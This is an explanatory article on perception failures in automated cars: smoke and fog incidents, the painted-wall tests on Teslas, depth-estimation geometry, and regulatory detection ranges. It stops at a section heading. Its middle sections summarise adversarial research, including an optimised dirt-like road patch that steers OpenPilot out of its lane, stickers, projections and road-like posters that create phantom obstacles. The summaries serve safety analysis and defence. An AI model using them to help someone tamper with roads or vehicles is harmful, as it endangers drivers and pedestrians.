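Adding another kind of sensor is a plausible remedy for the Tesla crashes, because the system failed to detect vehicles that radar might have picked up. The Zoox car already had several kinds of sensor. Its mistake was to enter the smoke, and good sensors could make that mistake more likely.

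Smoke particles are often smaller than a micrometre, so a thermal camera working at wavelengths of around 10 micrometres can often record what is behind them, and radar waves pass through almost unaffected. If those sensors find no obstacle, software that only tries to avoid collisions may treat the lane as free. Lidar does detect smoke as scattered points, but it also detects exhaust fumes and the steam above a manhole. Engineers often filter out such points to prevent phantom braking, and the filter may also remove the smoke of a burning building. Zoox has not confirmed that any of this happened on 20 June.

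A human driver stays back because smoke across a road usually means a fire, with people and hoses around it. The software needs either a rule for this or enough training examples to learn it. It could treat dense smoke as a closed road, stop well short and look for another route, and ask a remote employee for help if it can't find one. It would sometimes stop for harmless steam. That causes a short delay if the car waits at the side of the road, but a car that stops in the lane can block a fire engine.

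Flashing lights, a fire engine parked across a lane or a report from the fire department would each help a car decide that an unclear patch of grey is probably an emergency. Cones help too, but the first car may arrive before anyone has put them out, as happened to Zoox.

These clues don't help if the system ignores them or the driver isn't watching. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights on a Californian motorway and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was active, and nobody has shown that poor visibility played a part. But if the driver was asleep, he might have missed even a timely visual alert.

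Tesla now also runs cars that have no driver to alert. It began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). For these cars, the warning intervals in NHTSA's July request would have to become braking intervals, measured from when fog or smoke comes into view to when the car starts to slow down.

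## A picture of a road on a wall: the 2025 public tests and the problem of depth

A picture can mislead a self-driving car in two ways. Paint on a real road can lead the car out of its lane, and a solid object can look so much like open road that the car drives into it. In March 2025, Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, tested the second case by putting a foam wall with a picture of the road on it in front of a Tesla. The Tesla drove through the wall without braking.

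### Rober's six tests

Rober compared a Tesla Model Y, which relied on its cameras, with a test car from the lidar maker Luminar. The Tesla was running Autopilot, a simpler driver-assistance system than FSD. Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* describes the Luminar car as a prototype based on the Lexus RX. Overclock3D's *YouTuber defeats Tesla Autopilot in cartoonish fashion* calls it a Volvo EX90, probably by mistake, but gives the clearest list of the six scenarios.

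| Scenario | Tesla with Autopilot | Lexus with lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy standing in the road | Passed | Passed |
| Child dummy running into the road | Passed | Passed |
| Standing dummy in artificial fog | Failed | Passed |
| Standing dummy in artificial rain | Failed | Passed |
| Standing dummy with bright headlamps facing the car | Passed | Passed |
| Wall with a picture of the road | Failed | Passed |

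The Tesla reached the wall at about 40 mph (64 km/h). At that speed, a car that starts braking after half a second needs 32 m to stop on dry asphalt, so the Tesla would have had to recognise the wall from at least that far away. Rober argues that lidar detects the wall regardless of the picture, and that people would notice small flaws in the picture and stop. Singh, in *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video*, thinks the wall would probably fool some human drivers too. Neither seems to have tested how human drivers would react.

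The fog and rain tests matter more for everyday driving, but the press reports don't say how thick the fog was. With visibility below about 50 m, the lidar might not have detected the dummy in time for the Lexus to stop from 40 mph.

All six scenarios also had an obstacle in the road, so the right response was always to brake or swerve, and a car that braked for every shadow would have passed them all. A fairer comparison would include harmless scenes, such as a bridge, a puff of steam or a poster beside the road, to show how often each car brakes unnecessarily.

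### What the critics got right

Tesla's supporters first objected to how Rober used Autopilot. Tesla North's *Busted* (2025) quotes a viewer who noticed that he engaged it at 39 mph in the published video, but at 42 mph and much closer to the wall in the crash footage. The two clips therefore seem to show separate runs. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) argues that any Tesla would have crashed with Autopilot engaged so late. This criticism is fair if Rober engaged it less than about 35 m from the wall, the stopping distance from 42 mph, but nobody seems to have published how far away he was. The car's automatic emergency braking, which normally works without Autopilot, did not stop the car either.

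Others accused Rober of switching Autopilot off just before the crash. According to Tangermann in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*, Rober replied that it had disengaged by itself 17 frames before impact, while his feet were off the pedals. If the clip runs at 30 frames a second, the car was then about 11 m from the wall. Even with full braking from that point, it would have hit the wall at more than 50 km/h, so the disengagement did not cause the crash. ZME Science mentions 16 other cases in which Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact. Critics suspect that Tesla wants to avoid liability, but Tesla denies wrongdoing.

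Luminar's involvement is a good reason to want an independent test. The company supplied the Lexus and promoted the video, and its shares rose 27 per cent on 17 March, according to Transport Topics' *Luminar Stock Jumps as Viral Video Backs Its Tech Over Tesla*. Rober said that Luminar had not paid him. The video was also entertainment, with an exaggerated hole in the wall. Rober used several takes and did not publish a full count of runs and results, so the video shows that the crash could happen but not how often it would.

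The last major objection was that Rober should have used FSD in a video titled "Can You Fool a Self Driving Car?", and another YouTuber soon ran a test with FSD.

### Kyle Paul's repetitions

Later that month, Kyle Paul, a Tesla owner, ran the wall test twice with FSD, using cars with two generations of Tesla's computer and cameras, Hardware 3 and Hardware 4. Hardware 4 has higher-resolution cameras and can process more data.

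| Test | Car | Hardware | FSD version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2022 Model Y | 3 | 12.5.4.2 | Paul had to brake every time |
| First | 2025 Cybertruck | 4 | 13.2.8 | Stopped every time |
| Second | 2022 Model Y | 3 | 12.6.1 | Paul braked twice, then let it drive through the wall |
| Second | 2024 Model Y | 4 | 13.2.8 | Stopped every time |

In the first test, a truck supported the wall, so a crash would have wrecked the car (Dnistran, 2025, *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*). Paul drove the Model Y at about 40 mph and braked hard when the wall did not appear on its screen. He then crept forward, and the wall appeared only when the car was almost touching it, after the car's shadow had fallen on the picture (Tangermann, *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall*). Rober suggested that the ultrasonic parking sensors,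 rather than the cameras, may have detected the wall at that point, according to Carscoops.

Several of the objections to Rober's video don't apply to these tests. The older Model Y still failed, even though FSD was on and, in one run MotorBiscuit describes, Paul deliberately let the car drive for a while before it reached the wall.

But the tests can't show why the newer cars stopped. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* notes that Paul's wall was less convincing than Rober's, and that he tested the Cybertruck in fading light. The picture's daylight colours stood out more in the evening. The Cybertruck also has a different shape, and its camera probably sits higher.

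Notebookcheck's *Model Y HW3 vs HW4 fake wall crash test* describes the second test, which used two Model Ys and so removed the difference in shape. The two cars still differed in their computers, cameras and software. Singh calls the cause unclear, but suggests that the higher-resolution cameras, and version 13's ability to process their images at full resolution, may have made the difference. Running version 12 on the newer car, with the same wall in the same light, would have helped to separate the effects of hardware and software.

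More runs would help too. A car that fails half the time has a one-in-eight chance of passing three runs in a row. A tester would need 59 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails less than 5 per cent of the time, and would also have to vary the wall and the light.

No one appears to have publicly repeated the wall test with 2026 software. *Man does his own Looney Tunes-style wall experiment with Tesla's autopilot* (Thompson, 2025) appeared in December 2025 but describes Paul's test from March. AMCI Testing (2026) drove more than 1,000 miles in fair weather with FSD 14.3.4 and found it dramatically improved, but had not yet tested it in rain or fog.

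The closest later test used ordinary objects. In *Tesla's FSD Is Put to the Ultimate Test*, Richman describes how another YouTube channel hid a child dummy behind a leading car, which then swerved to reveal it. FSD avoided the dummy in several runs, but it touched a chair in one run and hit cones falling from a trailer. The results help judge how FSD reacts, but all the objects looked like what they were, so the test didn't show whether FSD can recognise a flat picture.

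### How a picture reproduces distance

A camera can receive the same light from a lorry 100 m away and from a picture of that lorry on a wall 40 m away. Software that works from a single image must therefore estimate distance from cues. *DepthCues* (2024), a benchmark for vision models, covers six cues that people also use, all of which a good photograph contains: an object's height in the image, light and shadow, one object hiding part of another, perspective, size, and the way a surface's texture looks finer with distance.

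Take height in the image. On a level road, a point at distance Z appears

y = fh/Z

pixels below the horizon, where h is the camera's height and f its focal length measured in pixels. For a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the road 40 m away appears 75 pixels below the horizon, and the road 100 m away 30 pixels below. Software can reverse the formula to calculate distance. If a picture on a wall puts a lane marking 30 pixels below the horizon, the result is 100 m, although the wall may be only 40 m away.

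A straight, level road works particularly well for this trick. If the picture's viewpoint is as high as the camera and in the middle of the lane, the pictured lane lines continue the real ones at every distance, so every camera image looks right. If the camera is at a different height, the image contains a small clue, which might have helped the Cybertruck. For a camera 20 cm higher than the picture's viewpoint, the pictured horizon is 20 cm too low on the wall, or 10 pixels too low in the image at a distance of 40 m.

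Two cameras provide better evidence. An object appears in slightly different places in their images, and the shift is

d = fB/Z

where B is the distance between the cameras. If they are 10 cm apart and have the same focal length as before, a real lorry 100 m away shifts by 2 pixels and the distant horizon by almost none. On a wall 40 m away, the lorry, the horizon and the sky all shift by 5 pixels, which shows that they lie on one flat surface.

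Lighting can also reveal that the road is a picture. The shadows in a photograph don't move with the sun as real ones do. At night, headlamps light a wall much more evenly than a road that stretches into the distance. At the edges of the wall, a tree or cloud in the picture may not quite match the real one behind it. A more carefully made print in better light would remove many of these clues.

### How the image grows on approach

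Even a car with one camera can detect the wall by moving. When a car drives s metres towards a real object at distance Z, the object's image grows by a factor of Z/(Z − s). Everything pictured on a wall at distance D grows by D/(D − s), however far away it seems to be. Suppose the car is 40 m from a wall, and from there the picture exactly matches the real road. The table shows how much the image of each object grows.

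| Distance the object seems to have | Real road, after 10 m | Picture, after 10 m | Real road, after 20 m | Picture, after 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 25% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 100 m | 11% | 33% | 25% | 100% |
| 400 m | 3% | 33% | 5% | 100% |

At 40 mph, a car covers the first 10 m in just over half a second. A lorry 2.5 m wide that seems to be 100 m away starts out 50 pixels wide. After those 10 m, a real lorry would be about 56 pixels wide, while the pictured one is 67, a difference software can easily measure.

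The growth also gives the time left until the collision. If an object's image is w pixels wide and grows by w′ pixels a second, then

w/w′ = D/v

where v is the car's speed. The software doesn't need to know the object's size or distance. At 40 m and 40 mph, every part of the wall gives the same answer, 2.2 seconds. On a real road, the answers would range from a second or two for nearby markings to minutes for distant hills.

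Software that estimates distance from each image separately could misinterpret this growth. The pictured lorry seems to be 100 m away at first and 50 m away after the car has driven 20 m, so the lorry appears to be driving towards the car at 60 mph. An oncoming lorry is plausible, but the trees, lane markings and clouds would also appear to rush towards the car, which is implausible. A program that tracks only vehicles would miss this contradiction.

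Paul's older Model Y had all this evidence in its video and still failed. Tesla has not explained why. One plausible reason is that a neural network learns to rely on cues that work in its training data, where almost every picture of a road shows a real road. Checking for flat surfaces would rarely have improved the network's results during training, so it would not have learned to check.

### Depth estimation tested on illusions

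In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this weakness in other depth models. They collected nearly 3,000 scenes with about 179,000 images, covering five types of illusion: paintings on walls or floors, printed or drawn pictures, videos on screens, holograms, and mirrors or other reflective surfaces. Most came from web videos. Mirror scenes were hard to find by searching, so they made them with AI video generators.

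They needed correct distances for the training images, but the depth model they used for labelling was completely wrong inside the illusions. They therefore outlined each illusion and part of the flat surface around it by hand. The software calculated the plane of that surface and placed the illusion in it. For the test, they photographed 72 real scenes with a pair of cameras and measured the distances with a lidar-based depth camera.

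The table gives the errors in the shift between the left and right images, which becomes larger as objects get closer.

| Method | What it uses | Average error | Pixels off by more than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 5.81 pixels | 61% |
| Depth Pro | One image | 12.26 pixels | 87% |
| Depth Pro, rescaled with the true distances | One image | 4.36 pixels | 45% |
| DUSt3R | Several images | 6.74 pixels | 53% |
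| VGGT | Several images | 6.16 pixels | 53% |
| Selective-RAFT | A stereo pair | 1.58 pixels | 23% |
| Yao and colleagues' system | A stereo pair and a vision-language model | 1.77 pixels | 27% |

The results for DUSt3R and VGGT matter most for a moving car. Both compare several views, which contained evidence that the pictures were flat, but Yao and colleagues found that the models still relied heavily on single-image cues. So giving a network more views may not be enough. Selective-RAFT, which explicitly matches points between two images, did much better.

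The test scenes were close to the cameras because the depth camera reaches only about 9 m. With the pair of cameras in the earlier example, an error of 1.58 pixels changes a distance of 3 m by only about 7 cm. At 40 m, the same error could make the wall appear anywhere from 30 to 58 m away. Averaging over the whole wall would reduce the error, but these results may not apply to a road at 40 mph. The researchers also fine-tuned models on their illusion images before testing, so a stereo system without this training might do worse.

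Their own system uses a vision-language model, an AI model trained on both images and text, to assess which depth cues are reliable. One part calculates distances from the stereo pair, and another estimates them from the left image alone. The vision-language model receives the left image, both sets of distances, and a question about whether the scene contains mirrors, glass or similar surfaces. Other networks turn its output into a confidence value for the stereo result at each pixel. The system uses the high-confidence stereo distances to correct the scale of the single-image estimate, then combines the two.

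On flat pictures, this complicated system did slightly worse than Selective-RAFT alone. It helped more on a separate set of images with many transparent and reflective objects, where stereo often fails because each camera receives a different reflection. On the transparent parts, 57 per cent of its estimates were off by more than two pixels, which is still poor but better than the best stereo method's 67 per cent. The question in the prompt was also about glass and mirrors, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a model could recognise a picture of a road.

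### Lidar, radar and other checks

Lidar is the most direct way to detect a printed wall, and it needs no training on pictures. In clear air, its range is several times the 32 m needed to stop from 40 mph. The software must still treat the wall as an obstacle, even if the camera's estimate differs.

Radar is not a reliable safeguard against painted walls. Rober's wall was made of foam, which is mostly air and reflects far less than a thousandth of a radar signal, so radar would probably have missed it. Radar should have received a strong echo from the truck behind Paul's first wall, but many older systems give little weight to echoes from stationary objects. A concrete wall reflects radar well, but those systems would give its echo little weight too.

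A car with only cameras can check how the image changes over time. If it starts checking 60 m from the wall at 40 mph, it has about 1.6 seconds before it must brake. In that time, the wall's image grows by 88 per cent, while that of a real lorry initially 100 m away grows by 39 per cent. This check needs no extra hardware, but the system must be designed or trained to do it.

Maps help when a picture shows a road where none exists. If the map shows a T-junction with a building behind it, the car should not trust an image of a road running straight through the building. But Rober's wall stood across a real road, so a map would have matched the false image. A map that included landmarks, such as a signpost 20 m beyond the wall, could still help if the picture left them out, but a picture made from a recent photograph of the same place would show them too.

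General reasoning about the scene could cover cases no one planned for. A person who notices a straight edge through the sky, a truck behind the picture and a film crew beside the road will suspect a trick. A vision-language model might detect the trick from the same clues, but a large model can be slow, and at 40 mph the car travels 18 m for every second the model takes to respond. It would be better to use such a model to slow the car early than to rely on it as the only check before braking.

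When the checks disagree, the car should assume the nearer surface is real if that surface is in the car's path. This will sometimes cause phantom braking, but rarely for a billboard beside the road, because the billboard is outside the car's path.

### Printed lorries, billboards and mirrors

Dnistran calls a wall like Rober's extremely unlikely on a real road, and there appears to be no documented case of a self-driving car hitting one outside a test. Someone who wanted to cause a crash would have to build a large wall and put it across a road, and a self-driving car would have to reach it before any human driver did. The test is mainly useful because it shows how a system judges distance, which also affects how it responds to more common objects.

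A lorry with a landscape printed on its rear doors poses a milder version of the painted wall's problem. It usually has visible wheels, lights and edges, and its movement helps radar detect it. A flat screen can make the picture more convincing because the image can move and stay current. In 2015, Samsung tested a lorry in Argentina that showed live video of the road ahead on its rear doors to help drivers overtake.

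An obstacle can blend into the background even without a picture on it. In May 2016, a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, running Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing the road. Tesla said that neither he nor Autopilot had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky.

Billboards and advertisements on buses more often cause the opposite error. A life-size picture of a pedestrian can make a car brake for someone who isn't there. The same depth checks help, because the pictured person is flat. On a bend, though, a billboard may briefly be straight ahead, so the car also has to work out where the road goes before deciding whether the billboard is in its path.

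Mirrors are harder to detect than pictures. A flat mirror 30 m away shows the approaching car's own reflection as an oncoming car 60 m away. The image grows exactly as a real car's would at that distance, and two cameras also place it at 60 m, so neither check reveals the mirror. Lidar can give the same false distance, because its pulse bounces off the mirror to the reflected object and returns along the same path. For a mirrored building at the end of a street, the best protection may be a map that shows where the road ends, or software that detects when an oncoming car's movements all match those of the car it is driving.

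## Paint and patches on a real road: the dirty-road experiments

A flat mark on a real road can shift the lane that a self-driving car's software detects, so the car steers out of its real lane. It can also make the software detect an obstacle where the road is clear, so the car brakes or swerves. The marked road is safe to drive on, unlike a wall with a road painted on it, so the danger comes entirely from the car's response.

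### From an image to the steering wheel

Lane centring is the part of driver assistance that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) describe the usual design. The software crops the camera image to the road ahead, and a neural network finds points on the left and right lane lines. The software then fits a curve to each line and plans a path midway between them. A controller calculates the steering angle needed to follow this path, and the process repeats with the next image.

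If the network wrongly detects lane lines bending to the left, the planned path bends too, and the car steers into a curve that doesn't exist. One bad image does almost no harm, because the system limits how fast the steering can change. In the cars that Sato and colleagues studied, the limit was 0.25° every hundredth of a second. At 45 mph (72 km/h), one bad image could move the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm.

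Repeated errors in the same direction add up quickly. If the steering keeps turning at its maximum rate, the sideways distance grows with the cube of the time:

y = v²rt³/(6L)

where v is the car's speed, r the rate at which the front wheels turn (in radians per second), t the time and L the distance between the axles. The formula ignores tyre slip. For a typical car at 45 mph with the same steering limit, it gives about 1 cm after a quarter of a second, 9 cm after half a second and 68 cm after one second. Sato and colleagues calculate that a car in the middle of an American lane starts to leave it after moving 28.5 cm on a local road or 73.5 cm on a motorway.

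### A pattern that resembles dirt

An ordinary stain might mislead a lane detector for an image or two. Sato and colleagues used a computer to search for a pattern that would mislead it continuously. They inserted a plain, asphalt-coloured patch into recorded images of a road and calculated how small changes in the patch's brightness would bend the planned path. They then adjusted the brightness slightly in whichever way bent the path most, and repeated both steps many times.

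The main difficulty was that once the car steered off course, every later camera image showed the road from a new position. The researchers therefore used a simple model of the car's motion to shift and rotate the later images. A simpler method, which optimised the pattern for one image at a time, succeeded in at most half of the cases.

The researchers used only shades of grey darker than the lane lines and kept the real lines visible. To a driver, the patch looks like a dirty road repair between normal lane markings. Of the 100 people they surveyed, fewer than a quarter would have taken over the steering before even the most visible patch took effect.

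### What the trials showed

The researchers tested OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can add to many ordinary cars. They took 40 ten-second recordings, half from motorways and half from local roads, and tried to steer the car left and right in each. They then tested other parts of the attack separately.

| Trial | What was real | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 recorded scenarios | Road images and lane-centring software | The simulated car left its lane in 97.5 to 100% of cases, after about 0.9 s on average |
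| Model road at 1:12 scale | Printed pattern, camera and software | The software steered 24.5° left (23.4° predicted), compared with 0.9° right without the pattern |
| Driving simulator | Software | The car hit a barrier or an oncoming lorry in all 360 runs |
| Toyota Camry at 28 mph (45 km/h) | Car and software, with false lane data fed in | The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all 10 runs |

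The average of 0.9 seconds is close to the shortest time the steering limit allows and much shorter than the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues take as a driver's average reaction time. A driver already holding the wheel might respond sooner, but would still have very little time.

The Camry's other safety features didn't prevent the collisions. Its lane departure warning didn't sound because it used the same false lane data. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency braking never activated. Cardboard boxes may be an unfair test of emergency braking, since they reflect radar weakly and don't look like cars.

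Nobody in these trials drove a real car over a full-size patch. The researchers had no private test track and couldn't safely or legally put the patch on a public road. The model-road tests showed that a printed pattern can mislead the camera, and the Camry tests showed that false lane data can cause a collision, so the full attack is plausible but unproven. How well a pattern works also depends on the software. Patterns made for one version of OpenPilot's lane detector worked on other versions 63 per cent of the time on average.

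### Earlier stickers and projections

Researchers had already misled a production car with marks on the road. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab first tried to make Autopilot miss a real lane line. This worked only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The lab suspected that Tesla had trained its network on many broken and partly hidden lines.

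A network that can complete a broken line from a few fragments may also detect a line where there is none. The team put some small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and the Tesla, which relied only on camera-based lane detection to steer, treated them as a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming one. The team recommended that the software recognise and ignore lanes that lead into oncoming traffic.

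Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern, because a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to. That answer is reasonable for a car moving slowly through an intersection, but weak for one that leaves its lane in 0.9 seconds. False lines also seem less effective where real ones exist. Sato and colleagues drew extra white lines on roads that already had lane markings, and these misled OpenPilot in at most 54 per cent of cases.

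*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments that used light instead of paint. When the researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a road, a Tesla Model X slowed from 18 to 14 mph. A stop sign shown for an eighth of a second in an advertisement on a digital screen made a Model X stop in the middle of the road. The car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but there was nothing solid for them to detect. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla had chosen to brake for anything the camera detected, as a precaution.

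### False obstacles from road-like posters

More recent work has made false obstacles harder for people to notice. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce posters that look like asphalt but make a camera-based 3D detector report a vehicle. Such a detector estimates the position and size of objects around the car, and the planning software relies on those estimates.

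The researchers inserted posters into recorded street scenes, 7 to 10 m ahead of the car, and tested six versions of three detectors. The detectors reported a false vehicle within 2 m of the poster's centre in 37 to 63 per cent of attempts. Without a poster, the figure was 1.5 per cent or less. Even an ordinary photograph of a vehicle, laid flat on the road, caused a false detection in 6 to 45 per cent of attempts.

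The researchers also printed a poster and filmed it with a real camera. The detector reported a false vehicle in 49 per cent of images in sunlight, 28 per cent in shade and 20 per cent indoors. They had trained the detector themselves for their own camera and didn't connect it to a car's brakes.

These success rates probably overstate the danger to a moving car. Wang and colleagues counted any detection with a confidence above 0.1 as a success, and a car that braked at such a low threshold would constantly brake for objects that aren't there. The short range also limits the effect. If the false vehicle appears 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the brakes respond after half a second, the car will have slowed only to about 44 km/h when it reaches the poster. Even that much braking could surprise a driver following closely.

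In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) used a drawing that looks stretched from most positions but resembles a solid vehicle from the approaching car's camera. In a simulator, detectors began to register it as a vehicle about 10 m away, and by 7 m most of them did so every time. The attack worked less well in rain. The researchers didn't test it on a real road.

### Tests of whole driving systems

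A wrong detection doesn't always cause a wrong manoeuvre. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) therefore describes a way to test complete driving programs in a simulator and counts how often they leave their lane or route.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated a newer version of OpenPilot together with emergency braking and a human driver. They fed the software errors as large as those that patches had caused in earlier studies, rather than showing it a patch. Attacks that steered the car sideways were hard to counter, although very alert drivers prevented more of the accidents. Emergency braking helped most when it used its own sensor instead of the compromised camera data.

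Some newer systems use a single network to turn sensor data directly into a driving path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on four planners of this general kind. In one recorded drive, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four. Across all the drives, one planner's score fell by at most 3.3 per cent, so success in one chosen scene is weak evidence of how a patch would perform on the average road.

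| Kind of system | Study | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Production driver assistance | Tencent Keen Security Lab; Nassi and colleagues | Real cars |
| OpenPilot | Sato and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | Recordings, simulators and a real car fed false data |
| Camera-based 3D detectors | Wang and colleagues | Recordings and printed posters |
| Ordinary object detectors | Shuvo and Hossain | Simulator |
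| Planners that output a driving path | *Off the Rails* | Recorded drives |

None of these studies tested a commercial driverless taxi, which usually has lidar and a detailed map as well as cameras.

### Repair strips, old lines and road art

Misleading marks are common even on roads nobody has tampered with. A strip of fresh tar over a crack can be as long, straight and narrow as a lane line. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, tested seven lane detectors on simulated scenes with 14 kinds of misleading feature. Cracks, repair strips, tyre marks and guard rails lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on average, and shadows by 7.2. The most severe versions of all the features lowered it by 19 points.

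Even a small loss can matter because the test is lenient. It counts a lane point as correct if it is within 20 pixels of its true position. With the simulated camera, 20 pixels is about 31 cm on the road surface 10 m away, more than the 28.5 cm that takes a car out of its lane on a local road.

Old lane lines are even harder, because they are real lines that no longer apply. After roadworks, the removed paint can leave a scar that shines more brightly in low sun than the new line. The scar may run for hundreds of metres, long enough for the error to build up over many images. The benchmark doesn't include old lines, so its results may understate the problem.

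Some towns have painted pedestrian crossings that look like raised blocks, to make drivers slow down. There appears to be no published test of how self-driving cars respond to them. Braking gently would do little harm, since people may be crossing, but an emergency stop could cause a rear-end collision.

A moving camera can reveal that such a block is flat. The camera from the previous section is 1.5 m above the road and has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. In its image, a mark on the road 20 m away and the top of a real block 75 cm high and 10 m away both appear 150 pixels below the horizon. After the car drives 5 m, the mark appears 200 pixels below the horizon and the top of the real block 300 pixels below.

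### Confirmation by lidar and radar

Lidar is a good check for false obstacles. A real car rises well above the road and returns many laser pulses, while a poster on the road returns points only at road level. In clear air, the software can safely dismiss an apparent vehicle 10 m ahead if lidar measures flat road there. Radar is a weaker check because it can miss a real pedestrian, and its software can give little weight to a stopped car.

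The extra sensor helps only if the software uses it to override the camera. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian had radar, but apparently acted on the camera alone. In fog, lidar may miss a real car too, so its failure to detect anything is poor evidence that the road is clear.

Lidar helps much less with a false lane line because real lane lines are flat too. Lidar can detect paint by how brightly it reflects, as Sato and colleagues point out, and it might not register a dirt pattern that the camera mistakes for a line. But a false line in ordinary road paint would look real to both sensors, and so would an old line that still reflects well. Lidar can still detect kerbs and barriers, which show where the car must not go but not which lane is correct.

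### Maps and other vehicles' paths

A detailed map can show where the lane should be. Sato and colleagues consider this more practical for driver assistance than adding lidar, but warn that errors in the car's estimated position could cause false alarms. If the position and the detected lane each had a typical error of 10 cm, the software might have to tolerate a difference of about 40 cm between the map and the detected lane to avoid frequent false alarms. By then, the car would already be leaving its lane on a local road.

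Comparing the shape of the road with the map works better. In the model-road trial, the software steered 24.5° to the left, which would put a typical car on a curve with a radius of about 100 m. If the map shows a straight road, the software can reject that curve before the car has moved far, even if its position estimate is slightly wrong.

The map must be independent of the camera and up to date. A map that the car builds from its sensors as it drives can contain the same error it is supposed to help detect. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack on such maps. After roadworks, an outdated map may match the old lines and conflict with the correct new ones.

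The paths of other vehicles can settle such a conflict. If ten cars have just followed the new lines, the old lines are probably obsolete. This method works poorly on an empty road, and Sato and colleagues designed their attack for a car with no traffic close ahead. Cars running the same software could also make the same mistake, so paths driven by people are better evidence.

### Agreement over time and abnormal patterns

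Waiting for an object to appear in several images protects well against brief projections. A car that required a stop sign to remain visible for half a second would ignore one that appeared for an eighth of a second. The delay is usually safe when the car detects a sign from far away, but not when a child runs into the road.

Paint stays in place, so waiting for more images before reacting helps less. At 50 km/h, a car crosses the zone from 10 to 7 m before a poster in about a fifth of a second, and a camera running at 20 images a second takes about four images in that time. Requiring five detections in a row might defeat the posters of Wang and colleagues, but a mark that worked from farther away would pass the test. A dirt pattern meant to mislead lane centring has to fool the software in many consecutive images anyway.

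Slower steering would give the driver more time, but under the formula that time grows only with the cube root of the slowdown. To extend it from 0.9 seconds to 2.5, the system would have to turn the wheel about 21 times more slowly, which is too slow for many bends.

Software can also look for the pattern itself. Sato and colleagues tried five ways of filtering the image, including compression, blurring and added noise. Whenever the filter was mild enough for the car to drive normally in every ordinary scenario, the attack still succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time. Retraining a detector on known posters worked better. It cut the success rate of an older, conspicuous poster from as much as 91 per cent to below 2 per cent, but the varied, road-like posters still succeeded about 20 per cent of the time.

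Nassi and colleagues instead checked whether a detected object was physically plausible. They used four small networks to assess its light, surroundings, surface and depth in the camera image, and the combined system reached a true-positive rate of 99.4 per cent with no false positives. This approach suits projected people and signs, which look out of place on close inspection, but it is less useful for an old lane line, which has the same light, surface and depth as a current one.

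When the lane lines conflict with the map or the traffic, the car should avoid sharp steering, slow down gently and alert the driver if there is one. Halving the speed gives about 60 per cent more time before a steering error takes the car out of its lane, and makes any collision much less severe.

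## What regulations require the car to perceive

UN rules set a minimum distance at which some automated cars must recognise a vehicle in their path. The UN, the European Union and the United States set no comparable distance for recognising ice or a picture of a road.

### The detection range in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. The car steers and controls its own speed, but a driver must take over on request. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The speed limit was originally 60 km/h, but since January 2023 approved systems may drive at up to 130 km/h.

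The manufacturer must declare the system's forward detection range, allowing for years of wear. The required minimum rises with the system's top speed, and the values above 60 km/h assume the car brakes at 5 m/s². At that deceleration, the minimums from 80 km/h upwards leave about half a second before braking must begin. The table compares three of these minimums with the distances a car needs to stop on dry asphalt and smooth ice after a half-second delay.

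| Top speed | Minimum detection range | Stopping distance, µ = 0.7 | Stopping distance, µ = 0.1 | Highest safe speed on ice with that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 29 m | 150 m | 32 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 70 m | 408 m | 46 km/h |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 113 m | 683 m | 60 km/h |

The minimums leave a margin on dry asphalt, because braking at 5 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of only 0.51. Wet asphalt can provide slightly less than that, and ice provides far less.

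When a car can't achieve the minimum detection range or the assumed braking, for example on slippery roads, the regulation requires the system to lower its top speed. The new limit must suit the car's actual detection range and braking ability, so that it can still stop behind a stationary vehicle or before a blocked lane. A car with a detection range of 150 m would have to slow to 60 km/h on smooth ice.

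To obey this rule, the car must detect ice, but the regulation doesn't specify from how far away or how reliably. The manufacturer only has to demonstrate its strategy to a technical service, the organisation that carries out approval tests and decides whether the strategy is good enough. A system that detects ice through its wheels might satisfy the technical service, but at 130 km/h it would detect the ice far too late to stop for a queue 150 m ahead.

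### Fog and false roads under the same regulation

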